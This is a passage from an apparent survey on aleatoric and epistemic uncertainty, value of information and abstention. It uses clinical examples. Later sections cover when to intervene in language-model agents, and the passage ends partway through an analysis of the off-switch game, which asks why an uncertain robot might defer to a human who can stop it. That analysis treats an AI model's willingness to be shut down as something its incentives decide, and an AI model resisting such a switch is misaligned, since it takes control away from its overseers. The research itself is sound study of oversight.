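Young therefore proposes three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and epistemic uncertainty that only a different source of data would remove. A defender of the usual definition can reply that "reducible" always meant reducible in principle, by some possible observation. Young accepts that this reading makes the definition consistent, but objects that much of the practice built on the definition assumes the additional data will be of the same kind. Systems that respond to high epistemic uncertainty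 by collecting more examples from the same source would keep enrolling adults.

New evidence can turn irreducible uncertainty into reducible uncertainty. In another of Young's examples, θ is the result of one fair coin toss and y is the result of another, independent toss. Knowing θ would reveal nothing about y, so the one bit of uncertainty about y is irreducible. Then a sensor reports whether the two results match. The forecaster is as unsure about y as before, but learning θ would now tell her y, so the whole bit has become reducible.

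### Whether entropy measures ignorance

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) accept the mathematics of the log-loss split but doubt that mutual information measures ignorance. They represent a learner's beliefs by a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of the outcome probability. They then list properties that a measure of uncertainty should have and look for violations.

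One of Wimmer and colleagues' requirements is that epistemic uncertainty should be highest when the learner knows nothing, which they represent by an even spread over every probability from 0 to 1. For that distribution, total uncertainty T is 1 bit, the aleatoric part A is 0.72 and the epistemic part E is only 0.28, so most of an ignorant learner's uncertainty counts as irreducible. E reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the learner is sure that the probability is either 0 or 1 and gives each an even chance. Such a learner, like someone considering patient B, already knows that the outcome is not a matter of chance. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than lack of knowledge.

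Whether this is a defect depends on what E is meant to measure. Hofman and colleagues define E as the loss that the learner could expect to avoid by finding out the true probability. Someone who learns that the probability is exactly 0 or 1 can then predict perfectly, while someone who starts from the even spread will often learn that it is near the middle and still have to guess. The first learner should therefore have the larger value if E measures the expected reduction in loss, but the objection stands if E is supposed to measure how little the learner knows.

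Wimmer and colleagues also require E to stay the same when a distribution shifts without changing width. But E is 0.039 bits for a uniform distribution from 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.043 bits for one from 0.45 to 0.85. This difference is smaller than the one they report, between 0.04 and 0.08. E changes because the logarithmic loss penalises an error of a given size more heavily near 0 or 1 than near one half.

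They also object, wrongly, that E can fall when a distribution becomes more spread out around the same mean. The distributions in their example have different means, 0.70 and 0.50. Hofman and colleagues show that greater spread around the same mean can never lower E for any loss-based measure.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) nevertheless repeats that claim and the other two, and adopts a split based on variance to avoid them. Variance stays the same when a distribution shifts, but as Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already noted, an even spread does not maximise it either. The variance is 0.083 for an even spread from 0 to 1, and 0.25 for the learner whose belief is split equally between 0 and 1.

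Variance can also miss disagreement between models, which *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) gives as a reason to use mutual information. Suppose one model predicts that a drug will either raise a patient's blood pressure by 10 points or lower it by 10, with equal probability, and another predicts no change. Both predictions have a mean change of zero, so E under squared error is zero, but mutual information is positive because the two predicted distributions differ.

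Other proposed replacements keep the logarithm. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) compares the candidate models with one another instead of with their average. Its measure corresponds to the expected regret of a forecaster who draws one model from the posterior and relies on it alone. It is never smaller than mutual information. For patient C it is 0.046 bits, about twice the mutual information. For patient B it is infinite, because each of her two candidate models assigns probability zero to the outcome that has probability one under the other. The measure is therefore a poor guide for a forecaster who can average the two models.

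Wimmer and colleagues' final objection is to adding A and E to get T. If a completely ignorant learner should have the highest possible T and the highest possible E, and the two share a scale, then A must be zero at the start of learning, even if the outcome is partly random. They suggest treating T − E as a lower bound on the true randomness. In the loss-based split, however, A is only the learner's current expectation of that randomness, so it can change as she learns. In three of four cases in their experiments, A, the estimated irreducible part, fell as the training set grew.

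### Several quantities under one name

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* makes the broader criticism that researchers use each term for several different quantities. "Aleatoric" can refer to the variability of the training data, the variability of the test data, the average entropy of the candidate models, or the entropy that would remain after unlimited data. "Epistemic" can refer to uncertainty about the parameters, mutual information, or the fall in predictive entropy that unlimited data would bring.

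The three meanings of "epistemic" give different amounts of uncertainty for patient C. The clinic assigns each of her two models a weight of 1/2, so it has one bit of uncertainty about θ. The mutual information is 0.023 bits. If unlimited data showed that the model with 3/4 was right, the entropy of the prediction would fall by 0.107 bits. If they showed that the other model was right, the entropy would rise by 0.062 bits, because 7/12 is closer to an even chance than 2/3 is. The mutual information is the average reduction, counting the rise as negative, and neither change is close to it.

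Bickford Smith and colleagues propose replacing the two terms with a quantity that states where the new data come from. For a data-gathering policy π that collects m new observations, the expected uncertainty reduction is

EUR(π, m) = T now − average of T after m observations collected under π

As m grows without limit, this becomes the part of the uncertainty that is reducible under π, and the rest is irreducible under π. The definition requires a loss function, a learning method and a policy, but no posterior over θ, so it also applies to models that return only a prediction.

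Under log loss, testing patient B for the gene would reduce the uncertainty by an expected 0.918 bits, while treating other people would not reduce it. For patient C, treating one more person like her would reduce the uncertainty by an average of only 0.0007 bits, compared with 0.023 bits for treating an unlimited number. For patient A, no policy reduces the uncertainty. These figures assume that the clinic's models predict the new data correctly on average. The true reduction depends on the real process that generates the data, which is usually unknown, so the decision-maker has to simulate future observations with the model whose uncertainty she is trying to measure.

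Mutual information relies on the same kind of simulation, which can make it a poor estimate of the long-run reduction. For a learner who starts with an even spread over a coin's possible biases, the estimate is that unlimited tosses will remove 0.28 bits of uncertainty about the next toss. They will actually remove a full bit if the coin always lands heads and nothing if it is fair. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested the estimate in simple simulations where the learner updated exactly and was certain to find the truth eventually. It was often far off when data were scarce and improved as they accumulated. In some earlier experiments, including those of Wimmer and colleagues, it would apparently have been more accurate to assume that all the uncertainty would disappear.

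Mutual information can be useful even when it is a poor estimate of the long-run reduction in predictive uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) uses it despite acknowledging its drawbacks, citing its wide use, conceptual basis and practical success. Much of that success has come in active learning, where a model chooses which examples people should label next. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that choosing examples by mutual information led to better predictions than choosing them by total entropy, even though total entropy tended to estimate the long-run reduction better. They suggest this is because active learning depends on the information gained from the next few labels. In their simulations, mutual information tracked the information about θ from a single new observation more closely than the long-run reduction.

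## Why the split often leaves the decision unchanged

Patients A and B are at opposite extremes of the split, but Chow's rule treats them alike. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe a common Bayesian argument for this, which is that the source of an agent's uncertainty may not matter when the agent has to make a decision. The argument is valid but rests on five assumptions. Most of the good reasons for separating the two kinds of uncertainty come from cases where one of these assumptions is false.

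### The argument

The assumptions are:

1. The decision-maker wants the lowest expected loss.
2. The loss depends only on the action and the outcome, and not on which model is right.
3. Abstaining has the same cost whatever the source of the doubt.
4. The decision-maker cannot learn anything more before this decision, and will not use its result in later ones.
5. She trusts her posterior.

Let a be any available action, including abstention. Its expected loss, averaged over outcomes within each model and then over models, is

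Σ_θ p(θ | D) Σ_y p(y | x, θ) · ℓ(y, a) = Σ_y [ Σ_θ p(θ | D) · p(y | x, θ) ] · ℓ(y, a)

= Σ_y p(y | x, D) · ℓ(y, a)

The first line changes the order of the sums, which is possible because ℓ(y, a) does not contain θ. The second replaces the bracket with the posterior predictive. Simeone (2026) derives the best action in the same way in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*. If two cases have the same posterior predictive and the same losses, every action has the same expected loss in both, so the best action is the same. For example, the probability that predicting a response is wrong is 1/3 for all three patients. For patient A, it is 1/3 under every model. For patient B, it is 0 under one model and 1 under the other, which averages to 1/3. For patient C, it is 5/12 under one model and 1/4 under the other, which also averages to 1/3.

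Hüllermeier and Waegeman say that the argument does not always apply, because an agent can often refuse or delay a decision. They are right about delay, since new evidence may arrive in the meantime. But the derivation still covers refusal at a fixed loss ε, which is just one more entry in the table of losses.

Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, reached the same conclusion using the example of failures at nuclear power plants. He defined a "definitive number" as a number that someone would assign as the probability of an event if she knew it. If she has to decide without further information, she should use the mean of her distribution for that number, not the median, which some people had suggested. For patient B, the definitive number is 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3, so the median is 1, and a doctor who used it would treat a response as certain.

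The argument would also hold under a weaker first assumption. Simeone also considers a risk-averse agent, who judges each action by the result it will equal or exceed with, say, 95% probability, and chooses the best. For a single decision, she would also treat A and B alike, because predicting a response has a 1/3 chance of a loss of 1 in both cases.

### Trusting the posterior

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) makes a more basic objection, that epistemic uncertainty cannot be "priced in" to loss minimisation. But in the Bayesian calculation, epistemic uncertainty does affect the expected loss, because the probability of 2/3 for patient B is an average over her two possible genotypes. The objection is stronger when a model's probabilities do not come from such an average, or come from a bad one.

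A predictor is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Simeone proves that treating a calibrated predictor's probabilities as true is the best policy among those that use no other information about the case. A measure of disagreement between models is other information, so it could still improve the decision even when the predictor is calibrated.

Suppose a calibrated predictor gives each of 900 patients a 2/3 chance of responding, and 600 respond. The candidate models agree about half of the patients, of whom 360 respond, and disagree about the other half, of whom 240 respond. If each refusal has a loss of ε = 0.35, predicting for everyone gives a total loss of 300. Refusing to predict for the patients about whom the models disagree reduces it to 90 + 450 × 0.35 = 247.5. A correct posterior that accounted for the disagreement would have given the two groups probabilities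 of 0.80 and 0.53, and Chow's rule would then have refused the same patients using only the total uncertainty.

### Ranking cases by total uncertainty

The total, T, is also the right quantity for ranking cases when a model must refuse a set share of them. Hofman and colleagues score a ranking by the area under its risk-coverage curve. With n cases, the first one answered counts at every level of coverage, so its loss has a weight of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The last one counts only at full coverage, so its loss has a weight of 1/n. The expected score is therefore lowest when the cases with the smallest expected losses come first. If a learner calculates each case's expected loss from her own beliefs, using the loss function that scores the answers, the result is T for that case.

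Two more patients show what can go wrong with a ranking by only one part of T. Patient F has a well-studied condition, like A, but her chance of responding is 0.9. Patient G is like B, except that the probability that she carries the gene variant is 0.9. Under 0-1 loss, their uncertainty divides as follows:

| Patient | Total | Irreducible part | Reducible part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
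| B | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| F | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |
| G | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |

Suppose the model must refuse two of the four patients. If it ranks them by total uncertainty, it refuses A and B, and the error rate on the other two is 0.10. If it ranks them by the irreducible part, it refuses A and F, and if it ranks them by the reducible part, it refuses B and G. In both of these cases the error rate on the remaining patients is 0.217, the same as the expected rate when two patients are refused at random. Ranking by the reducible part alone gives the right order if the irreducible part is the same for every case, as when the true labels are never ambiguous.

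Hofman and colleagues tested the rankings on Covertype, a dataset for predicting forest cover type from cartographic variables. Their model was a random forest, which here averaged the predictions of 20 decision trees. Disagreement among the trees represented epistemic uncertainty. The table gives the average 0-1 loss over all coverage levels, so lower is better. Each column is a loss function used to calculate the uncertainty. Brier loss is the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

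| Ranking by | Log loss | Brier loss | 0-1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 0.234 | 0.217 | 0.204 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.243 | 0.230 | 0.225 |
| Epistemic part | 0.276 | 0.266 | 0.233 |

Total uncertainty under 0-1 loss performed best, as the theory predicts. Entropy, the total under log loss, did worse because it can rank cases differently when there are more than two classes. For example, a prediction of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) has a higher entropy than one of (0.5, 0.5, 0), 1.37 bits versus 1 bit, but is wrong less often, 40% of the time versus 50%. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) also concludes that the best score under 0-1 loss is the probability of error, not an entropy.

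The evidence for matching the loss functions was weaker under other losses. In the log-loss test, the matching measure scored 0.916 and the Brier measure 0.915. In the Brier test, the matching measure scored 0.358 and the 0-1 measure 0.356. These differences are well within the variation between the three runs. On a second dataset, Poker Hand, the scores under 0-1 loss were 0.156 for the total, 0.193 for the epistemic part and 0.236 for the aleatoric part. The total did best on both Poker Hand and Covertype, while the epistemic part did better than the aleatoric part on Poker Hand but worse on Covertype.

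Hofman and colleagues warn that ranking by either part alone can be misleading. They also question the common practice of judging measures of aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty by such rankings, since neither part is the right quantity for the task. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) and *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) still rank test cases by epistemic uncertainty alone. A method can do well on such a test because its estimate happens to track the total error on that dataset. Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that ranking by the total, T, can also mislead, because a poor approximation to the posterior makes T a poor guide to the actual expected loss.

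### Predicting several outcomes together

The derivation still works if y stands for several outcomes, but the posterior predictive must then be a joint prediction, which gives a probability for every combination of them. This joint prediction differs between patient A and patient B. If we extend the earlier example from three courses of the drug to n, the probability that all n fail is (1/3)ⁿ for A but still 1/3 for B, whose genotype is the same every time. For five different patients like B, with unrelated genotypes, the probability that all fail would be 0.004.

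Whether this matters depends on how the losses combine. If the clinic adds up the losses from n predictions without learning from earlier results, the expected total is n/3 for both patients. If it needs at least one of five courses to work, the chance of success is 0.996 for A and 0.667 for B.

Myers (1993), in *The Need for Second-order Probability Distributions Under Repeated Trials with Nonlinear Utilities*, used this point against Cheeseman, who had claimed that a full distribution over an unknown probability leads to "exactly the same decision" as a single value, and against Kyburg, who had argued that such distributions add nothing conceptually. Myers agreed with both about single trials and about cases where the agent cares only about the average total.

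His example is a language program that applies inference rules 100 times, gaining a point for each success and losing one for each failure. One set of rules works half the time. Another is equally likely to work 75% or 25% of the time. The expected score is zero for both, but the first set usually scores close to zero and the second close to 50 or −50. A program that needed at least 30 points would have about a 0.2% chance of reaching that score with the first set and nearly a 50% chance with the second.

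The outcomes can be different events. In an example from Wen and colleagues, a service recommends two of four films, and the goal is for the user to enjoy at least one. The user is equally likely to be either of two types.

| Film | Chance that type 1 enjoys it | Chance that type 2 enjoys it | Chance for an unknown user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
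| 4 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Films 3 and 4 have the highest individual chances, but either type of user has a 0.27 × 0.50 = 0.135 chance of disliking both. Films 1 and 2 are almost certain to include one that the user enjoys. A service with only the last column might multiply the probabilities as if the outcomes were independent. It would estimate the chance of success at 0.75 for films 1 and 2 and roughly 0.85 for films 3 and 4, and recommend the wrong pair.

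Joint predictions also indicate whether more data could resolve a doubt. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that predicts with equal probability that a random person would call a drawing a rabbit or a duck. Either people disagree about the drawing, or the network has had too little training to predict their answers. A joint prediction for two people distinguishes these possibilities. If each of the four combinations has a probability of 1/4, the first person's answer would not change the prediction for the second. If two rabbits and two ducks each have a probability of 1/2, the first answer would determine the prediction for the second.

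Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this idea into a measure. They train a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question and let it see one answer while it predicts the other. If its probabilities were already right, seeing the first answer would not help. For an answer y, they calculate

V(y) = p(y) · [ p(second answer is y | first answer is y) − p(y) ]

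For a response to the drug, V is 0 for patient A, 0.222 for B and 0.007 for C. These values equal the reducible parts of their uncertainty under squared error, because V is the variance of the response probability across the candidate models. A developer can therefore calculate this version of the split from calibrated joint predictions alone. The method needs two independent answers to each training question, which are easy to get when several people can label an image but harder to get when a patient can take a treatment only once.

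Osband and colleagues prove that in at least one decision problem, a network with a small log loss on single predictions leads to choices no better than random guesses. But a small log loss on joint predictions guarantees near-optimal choices in any problem that depends on those outcomes. Wen and colleagues show that if rewards range from 0 to 1, the expected reward is within √(2d) of the best possible, where d is the extra log loss on joint predictions compared with the exact posterior, measured with natural logarithms. This guarantee is loose, since a d of 0.02 allows a shortfall of 0.2.

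Standard tests of single predictions can miss this difference between models. Osband and colleagues added a small network, the epinet, to an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifier's single predictions hardly changed, but its joint predictions became better than those of an ensemble of 100 networks. Wen and colleagues cite an opposing view that joint scores add little in practice to scores for single predictions. The choice of test inputs may partly explain the disagreement. According to Osband and colleagues, a random sample of complex inputs may need to be very large before joint scores provide new information, so they used a special sampling scheme.

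### Learning from one decision to the next

Repeated decisions can also let the clinic learn, which breaks the fourth assumption. Suppose each patient needs a new decision every month for five months. The clinic gives the drug only when the model predicts a response, and it finds out whether the drug works only by giving it. A wrong prediction has a loss of 1, and an abstention has a loss of 0.2.

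| Patient | Expected total loss if the model answers every month | Total loss if it abstains every month |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.667 | 1.000 |
| B | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| C | 1.667 | 1.000 |

The model should now answer for B and abstain for A, even though their posterior predictives are the same in the first month. The first answer for B has a 1/3 chance of being wrong, but the result reveals her genotype, so the next four predictions are certain to be right. With only one month, the model should abstain for her too, because the expected loss from answering is 0.333 and the loss from abstaining is 0.2. Two months are enough to change the decision, since abstaining twice has a loss of 0.4, while the expected loss from answering is still 0.333.

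The uncertainty about Patient C is partly reducible, but the model should still abstain for her. Even if the more favourable of her two models were right, predictions would be wrong 25% of the time, and abstaining would have a lower loss. Whether to abstain also depends on the clinic's access to results. If the clinic gave everyone the drug whatever the model predicted, it would learn B's genotype anyway, and the model should abstain for B in the first month.

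Wen and colleagues describe a similar problem with K options. All but one pay out half the time. The last is equally likely to always pay out or never pay out, so every option has a 0.5 chance of paying out on the first try. The best plan is to try the last option first, keep choosing it if it pays out, and switch otherwise. This gives an expected 0.75 payouts per try from the second try onwards. An agent that relies on single predictions cannot tell this option from the others, so the average number of tries it needs to find the best plan is proportional to K. In other problems the agent can pay for information before it acts, as the clinic could by ordering B's genetic test.

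### Relaxing the other assumptions

A decision-maker who judges actions by their worst expected loss under any candidate model, instead of the average, would answer for A at ε = 0.35 but abstain for B, because either prediction for B is certain to be wrong under one of her models. A loss that counts only the errors that knowing the right model would have prevented also gives a reason to abstain for B but not for A. Paplhám and colleagues place this objective and ordinary selective classification at opposite ends of a family of tasks that weight the two kinds of uncertainty differently. When abstaining means passing the case to a person, the expected loss from abstaining depends on what that person knows, and a geneticist might be able to settle B's case but not improve on the prediction for A. Another reasonable prior might give B a very different chance of responding while leaving A's at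 2/3, so a clinic that distrusts its prior may need a rule that does not depend on a single prior.

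## The value of finding out more before answering

Patients A and B need the same decision if the clinic has to decide at once. If it can order a test first, the reducible part of their uncertainty matters, because the test could improve B's prediction but not A's. The value of information is the expected fall in loss from seeing some evidence before deciding. Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), separated the expected value of perfect information, which comes from learning the unknown quantity exactly, from the expected value of sample information, which comes from evidence that may be incomplete or wrong. Howard, in *Information Value Theory* (1966), described perfect information as a clairvoyant's report and asked how much a decision-maker should pay for it.

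### Learning which model is right

Suppose the clairvoyant will reveal θ but not the outcome. If the model has to answer, its expected loss is T without this information and A with it, so the information is worth T − A = E. The reducible uncertainty E therefore equals the expected value of perfect information about θ when the model must answer.

If the model can abstain, it has one more option both before and after the report, with a loss of ε. Let r_θ(x) be the expected loss of the best prediction when θ is right. The value of learning θ becomes

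min(T, ε) − Σ_θ p(θ | D) · min(r_θ(x), ε)

The table gives this value for the three patients under 0-1 loss.

| Patient | Model must answer | Can abstain at ε = 0.35 | Can abstain at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| C | 0 | 0.033 | 0 |

Patient C has no reducible uncertainty under 0-1 loss, because both of her models favour a response, yet learning θ is worth 1/30 to her at ε = 0.35. If the model that gives a response probability of 7/12 is right, predicting a response is wrong with probability 0.417, and abstaining reduces the expected loss by 0.067. If the model that gives 3/4 is right, answering is still better. Each model has a probability of one half, so the expected saving is 1/30. The information has value only because it could change whether to abstain. When ε is below 1/4, abstaining is better whichever model is right, and when ε is above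 5/12, answering is better whichever is right, so the information has no value in either range.

Abstention can also lower the value of information. At ε = 0.2, abstaining for patient B lowers the expected loss from 0.333 to 0.2, which leaves less loss for a genetic test to remove. Ordering tests whenever E is large would overvalue B's test in this case and, at ε = 0.35, would miss the value of evidence about C.

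### Paying for an imperfect test

Real tests make mistakes. If z is the result of a test, its value before any fee is

min(T, ε) − Σ_z p(z | x, D) · min(T after z, ε)

Suppose patient B's gene test is 90% accurate for both carriers and non-carriers. A positive result raises the probability that she is a carrier from 0.667 to 0.947, and a negative result lowers it to 0.182. The clinic would follow the result in both cases and be wrong 10% of the time. The test is therefore worth 0.333 − 0.100 = 0.233, and the clinic should order it if the fee, measured in the same units as the loss, is less than 0.233.

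| Accuracy of the test | Value if the model must answer | Value if it can abstain at ε = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 90% | 0.233 | 0.233 |
| 70% | 0.033 | 0.082 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.037 |

The test with 60% accuracy is useless to a model that must answer, because a response is still the more likely outcome after a negative result, so the model would predict one either way. But a negative result raises the probability of error to 0.429, at which point a model that can abstain should. At a fee of 0.05, the test with 70% accuracy is worth ordering only if the model can abstain.

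De Neufville points out in *Information Gathering as a Strategy* that the value of perfect information is an upper limit on the value of any real test of the same quantity. It is quick to calculate and can rule out a test whose fee is too high, but a real test may be worth much less than this limit. For patient C, the available evidence comes from treating another person like her. If that person does not respond, C's probability of a response falls to 0.646, and abstaining becomes slightly better than answering. The expected saving from this observation is only 0.0014 units of loss for one decision, compared with 0.033 for learning θ. If the clinic expects 1,000 more patients like C, the same observation would save about 1.4 units in total, not counting anything the clinic learns later.

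These values also depend on the model's forecast of the test result. The expected uncertainty reduction in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* equals the expected value of sample information if the learner simulates the new data with her own model and updates exactly. If that forecast is wrong, the calculated value will be wrong too. A clinic that believed a 60% accurate test was 90% accurate would follow every result and be wrong 40% of the time, more often than if it had never tested.

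### Good's theorem

None of the values in the tables is negative, because free evidence never raises a Bayesian's expected loss as calculated from her own probabilities. Good proved this in 1967. Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Good was answering a challenge from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on everything she knows to one based only on, say, the choice of jockey, if each is correct relative to its own evidence.

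The proof compares two plans. On one, the decision-maker picks a single action now. On the other, she sees the result z and then picks an action for that result. The inequality is

Σ_z [ min over a of Σ_y p(y, z) · ℓ(y, a) ] ≤ min over a of Σ_z Σ_y p(y, z) · ℓ(y, a)

For each result z, the best action given z does at least as well as the action she would have picked without looking. Summing over the results preserves the inequality. The two sides are equal only if some single action is best after every possible result. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that chooses a tax regime for each state separately, which can do no worse than choosing one national regime because the government could choose the same regime for every state.

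Versions of the argument are older than Good's note. Torsell traces the argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and a 1954 proof by the statistician L. J. Savage.

The theorem concerns expected loss, so evidence can still mislead in a particular case. Without a test, the clinic predicts that patient B will respond, which is right if she is a carrier. With the 90% accurate test, a carrier has a 10% chance of a wrong prediction. The test is still worth having because it lowers the chance of error for non-carriers from 100% to 10%.

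The proof also needs several conditions:

- **The evidence is free.** Ahmed and Salow include time and lost opportunities among the costs. A test that takes a week is not free for a patient who needs treatment today.
- **Looking does not change the facts.** Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, recalls a film in which Costello must keep a match dry. Asked whether he is sure that it is dry, he replies that he lit it a little while ago to check.
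- **The decision-maker expects to use the evidence well.** She must be certain that she will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the action with the lowest expected loss. Someone who expects to panic at a positive result may have reason to avoid the test.
- **She can tell which result she got.** Ahmed and Salow imagine a glance at an unmarked clock whose single hand has 60 possible positions. The glance narrows the position to the true one and its two neighbours, but she does not know exactly which three positions her evidence leaves open. If the true number is odd, two of the three are even, and vice versa, so her evidence always favours the wrong answer to "odd or even?". If she can pay 60 cents for a bet on either answer that returns a dollar if it wins, looking leads her to buy the losing bet.

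Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers dispute this account of what a glance reveals, but the account only has to be possible to show that the theorem is not a platitude. The theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act partly as evidence about the state of the world, and it can fail for a decision-maker who has no single prior. For a clinic ordering ordinary tests, the assumptions most likely to fail are that the evidence is free and that people will use it well.

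### Information gain and decision value

Information gain is the expected fall in entropy from seeing the evidence. It equals the value of information for someone who must state a probability and is scored by the logarithmic loss. With other losses, ranking two questions by information gain can put them in the wrong order.

Patient G carries the gene variant with probability 0.9, so predicting a response without a test has an expected loss of 0.1. Suppose the clinic can run one of two free tests. The confirming test has a 0.7 probability of proving that she is a carrier, and otherwise lowers her chance of being one to 2/3. The excluding test has a 0.04 probability of proving that she is not a carrier, and otherwise raises her chance of being one to 0.9375.

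| Test for patient G | Information gain about her response | Fall in expected 0-1 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming | 0.194 bits | 0 |
| Excluding | 0.145 bits | 0.04 |

A clinic that chose its tests by information gain would pick the confirming test, even though the result cannot affect its decision. The model should predict a response whatever that result is, even if it can abstain at ε = 0.35. The excluding test provides less information, but it occasionally shows that this prediction would be wrong.

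That comparison assumes the clinic must decide after one test. Suppose it can also order a perfect gene test for a fee of 0.15. For patient G, the fee is more than the expected loss of 0.1 from answering at once, so the perfect test alone isn't worth ordering. But if the clinic runs the free confirming test first, it needs the perfect test only in the 30% of cases where the first one fails to confirm that she is a carrier. The expected cost of this plan is 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045, less than half the loss from answering at once. The confirming test, which has no value by itself, is therefore worth 0.055 when the clinic can follow it with the perfect test.

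### Deciding when to stop

The recursive formula for V given earlier covers such sequences. Mathematicians call these optimal stopping problems because the decision-maker chooses after each result whether to stop or continue, instead of fixing the number of tests in advance.

Suppose the clinic can repeat the gene test with 70% accuracy on patient B as often as it likes, and that the errors are independent. A positive and a negative result cancel out, so only the difference between their counts matters. At a fee of 0.07 per test and ε = 0.35, the best plan is to test once, predict a response if the result is positive, and abstain if it is negative. The expected loss, including the fee, is 0.322, compared with 0.333 for answering immediately.

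At a fee of 0.05, the clinic should keep testing until positive results lead by one, then predict a response, or until negative results lead by three, then predict no response. The expected total cost falls to 0.292. At this lower fee, the model never abstains, because after a single negative result further testing has an expected cost of 0.328, below the 0.35 for abstaining. Predicting no response takes more evidence than predicting a response because B starts with a 2/3 chance of being a carrier.

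The assumption of independent errors matters here. If the laboratory misreads B's sample because of some feature of her DNA, every repetition will give the same wrong result, and only a different kind of test would help. Waiting may also become more harmful over time, as when a disease progresses, and it is then right to stop sooner.

### Equal risk and unequal benefit from intervening

Many systems seek help when the risk of failure exceeds a threshold. Such a rule must treat patients A and B alike, since both have a risk of 1/3. However, a perfect gene test with a fee of 0.1 reduces B's expected loss by 0.233 after the fee, while testing A wastes the fee. If the clinic sees equal numbers of both, the average loss, including fees, is 0.333 if it tests nobody and 0.267 if it tests everyone. Testing only the patients like B lowers it to 0.217, which no threshold on risk can achieve.

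Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, define the relevant quantity for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps. Let h be the history of the task so far, and Q_i(h) the expected utility of an intervention i, such as handing the task to a stronger model. The intervention advantage is

τ_i(h) = Q_i(h) − Q_continue(h)

The system should intervene if intervening has a higher expected utility than letting the agent continue, and no other action has a higher expected utility still. The risk of failure is not enough to decide this, because it depends only on what happens if the agent continues. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) contrast an agent that may have opened the wrong file with one that may have sent an email to the wrong person. The chance that the task fails could be the same in both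 cases, but the agent can close the file and cannot recall the email.

Better calibration does not solve this problem. Rescaling a risk score with an increasing function leaves the cases in the same order, so every threshold rule on the new score is equivalent to one on the old score. Zhang and colleagues tested this in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They replayed an agent's run to a chosen point and from there tried continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting. Among cases with a predicted risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%. Recalibrating a separate confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but the average regret from using it (the shortfall from the best action) stayed at 0.318.

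Zhang and colleagues then trained two versions of the same predictor that differed only in what they predicted. Average regret was 0.513 with the version that predicted failure and 0.094 with the one that predicted the utility of intervening. Those tests used an ideal expert. In a further test on 300 new tasks, GPT-5.4, a stronger model than the agents, provided the help.

| Policy | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
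|---|---|---|
| Hand over when the risk of failure is high | 48% | 37% |
| Use a controller trained on the results of intervening | 35% | 45% |
| Hand over every task | 100% | 40% |

The size of the benefit depends on the help available. On two reasoning benchmarks where the model could only check its own answer, regret fell by just 0.029 and 0.019, and the smaller reduction was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Collecting the training data also required about twice the resources, because the researchers had to run the alternatives as well as the original action. Few real settings allow anyone to replay a case and try each option.

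An intervention can also do harm. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention*, studied language models that interrupt an agent with criticism during a task. If f is the fraction of interrupted runs that would otherwise have failed, r is the fraction of those that the criticism rescues, and d is the fraction of the others that it derails, then interrupting changes the success rate by f·r − (1 − f)·d. With r = 0.3 and d = 0.1, interrupting runs that would otherwise fail 20% of the time lowers the success rate by 2 percentage points, while interrupting runs that would otherwise fail 60% of the time raises it by 14. In their experiments, interruptions consistently hurt agents that usually succeeded, in some cases severely, while agents that usually failed gained about 1 to 3 points. Estimates of r and d from small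 pilot runs correctly predicted which agents would benefit.

### The off-switch game

The value of information also gives a machine a reason to let a person stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyse a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to decide whether to switch it off. The action has utility U for the human, and switching off has utility 0. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the difference in knowledge explicit. Nature draws U at the start, and the human knows the result, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

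A rational human permits the action when U is at least 0 and stops the robot otherwise. Compared with the better of acting and switching off, the robot's expected gain from waiting is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

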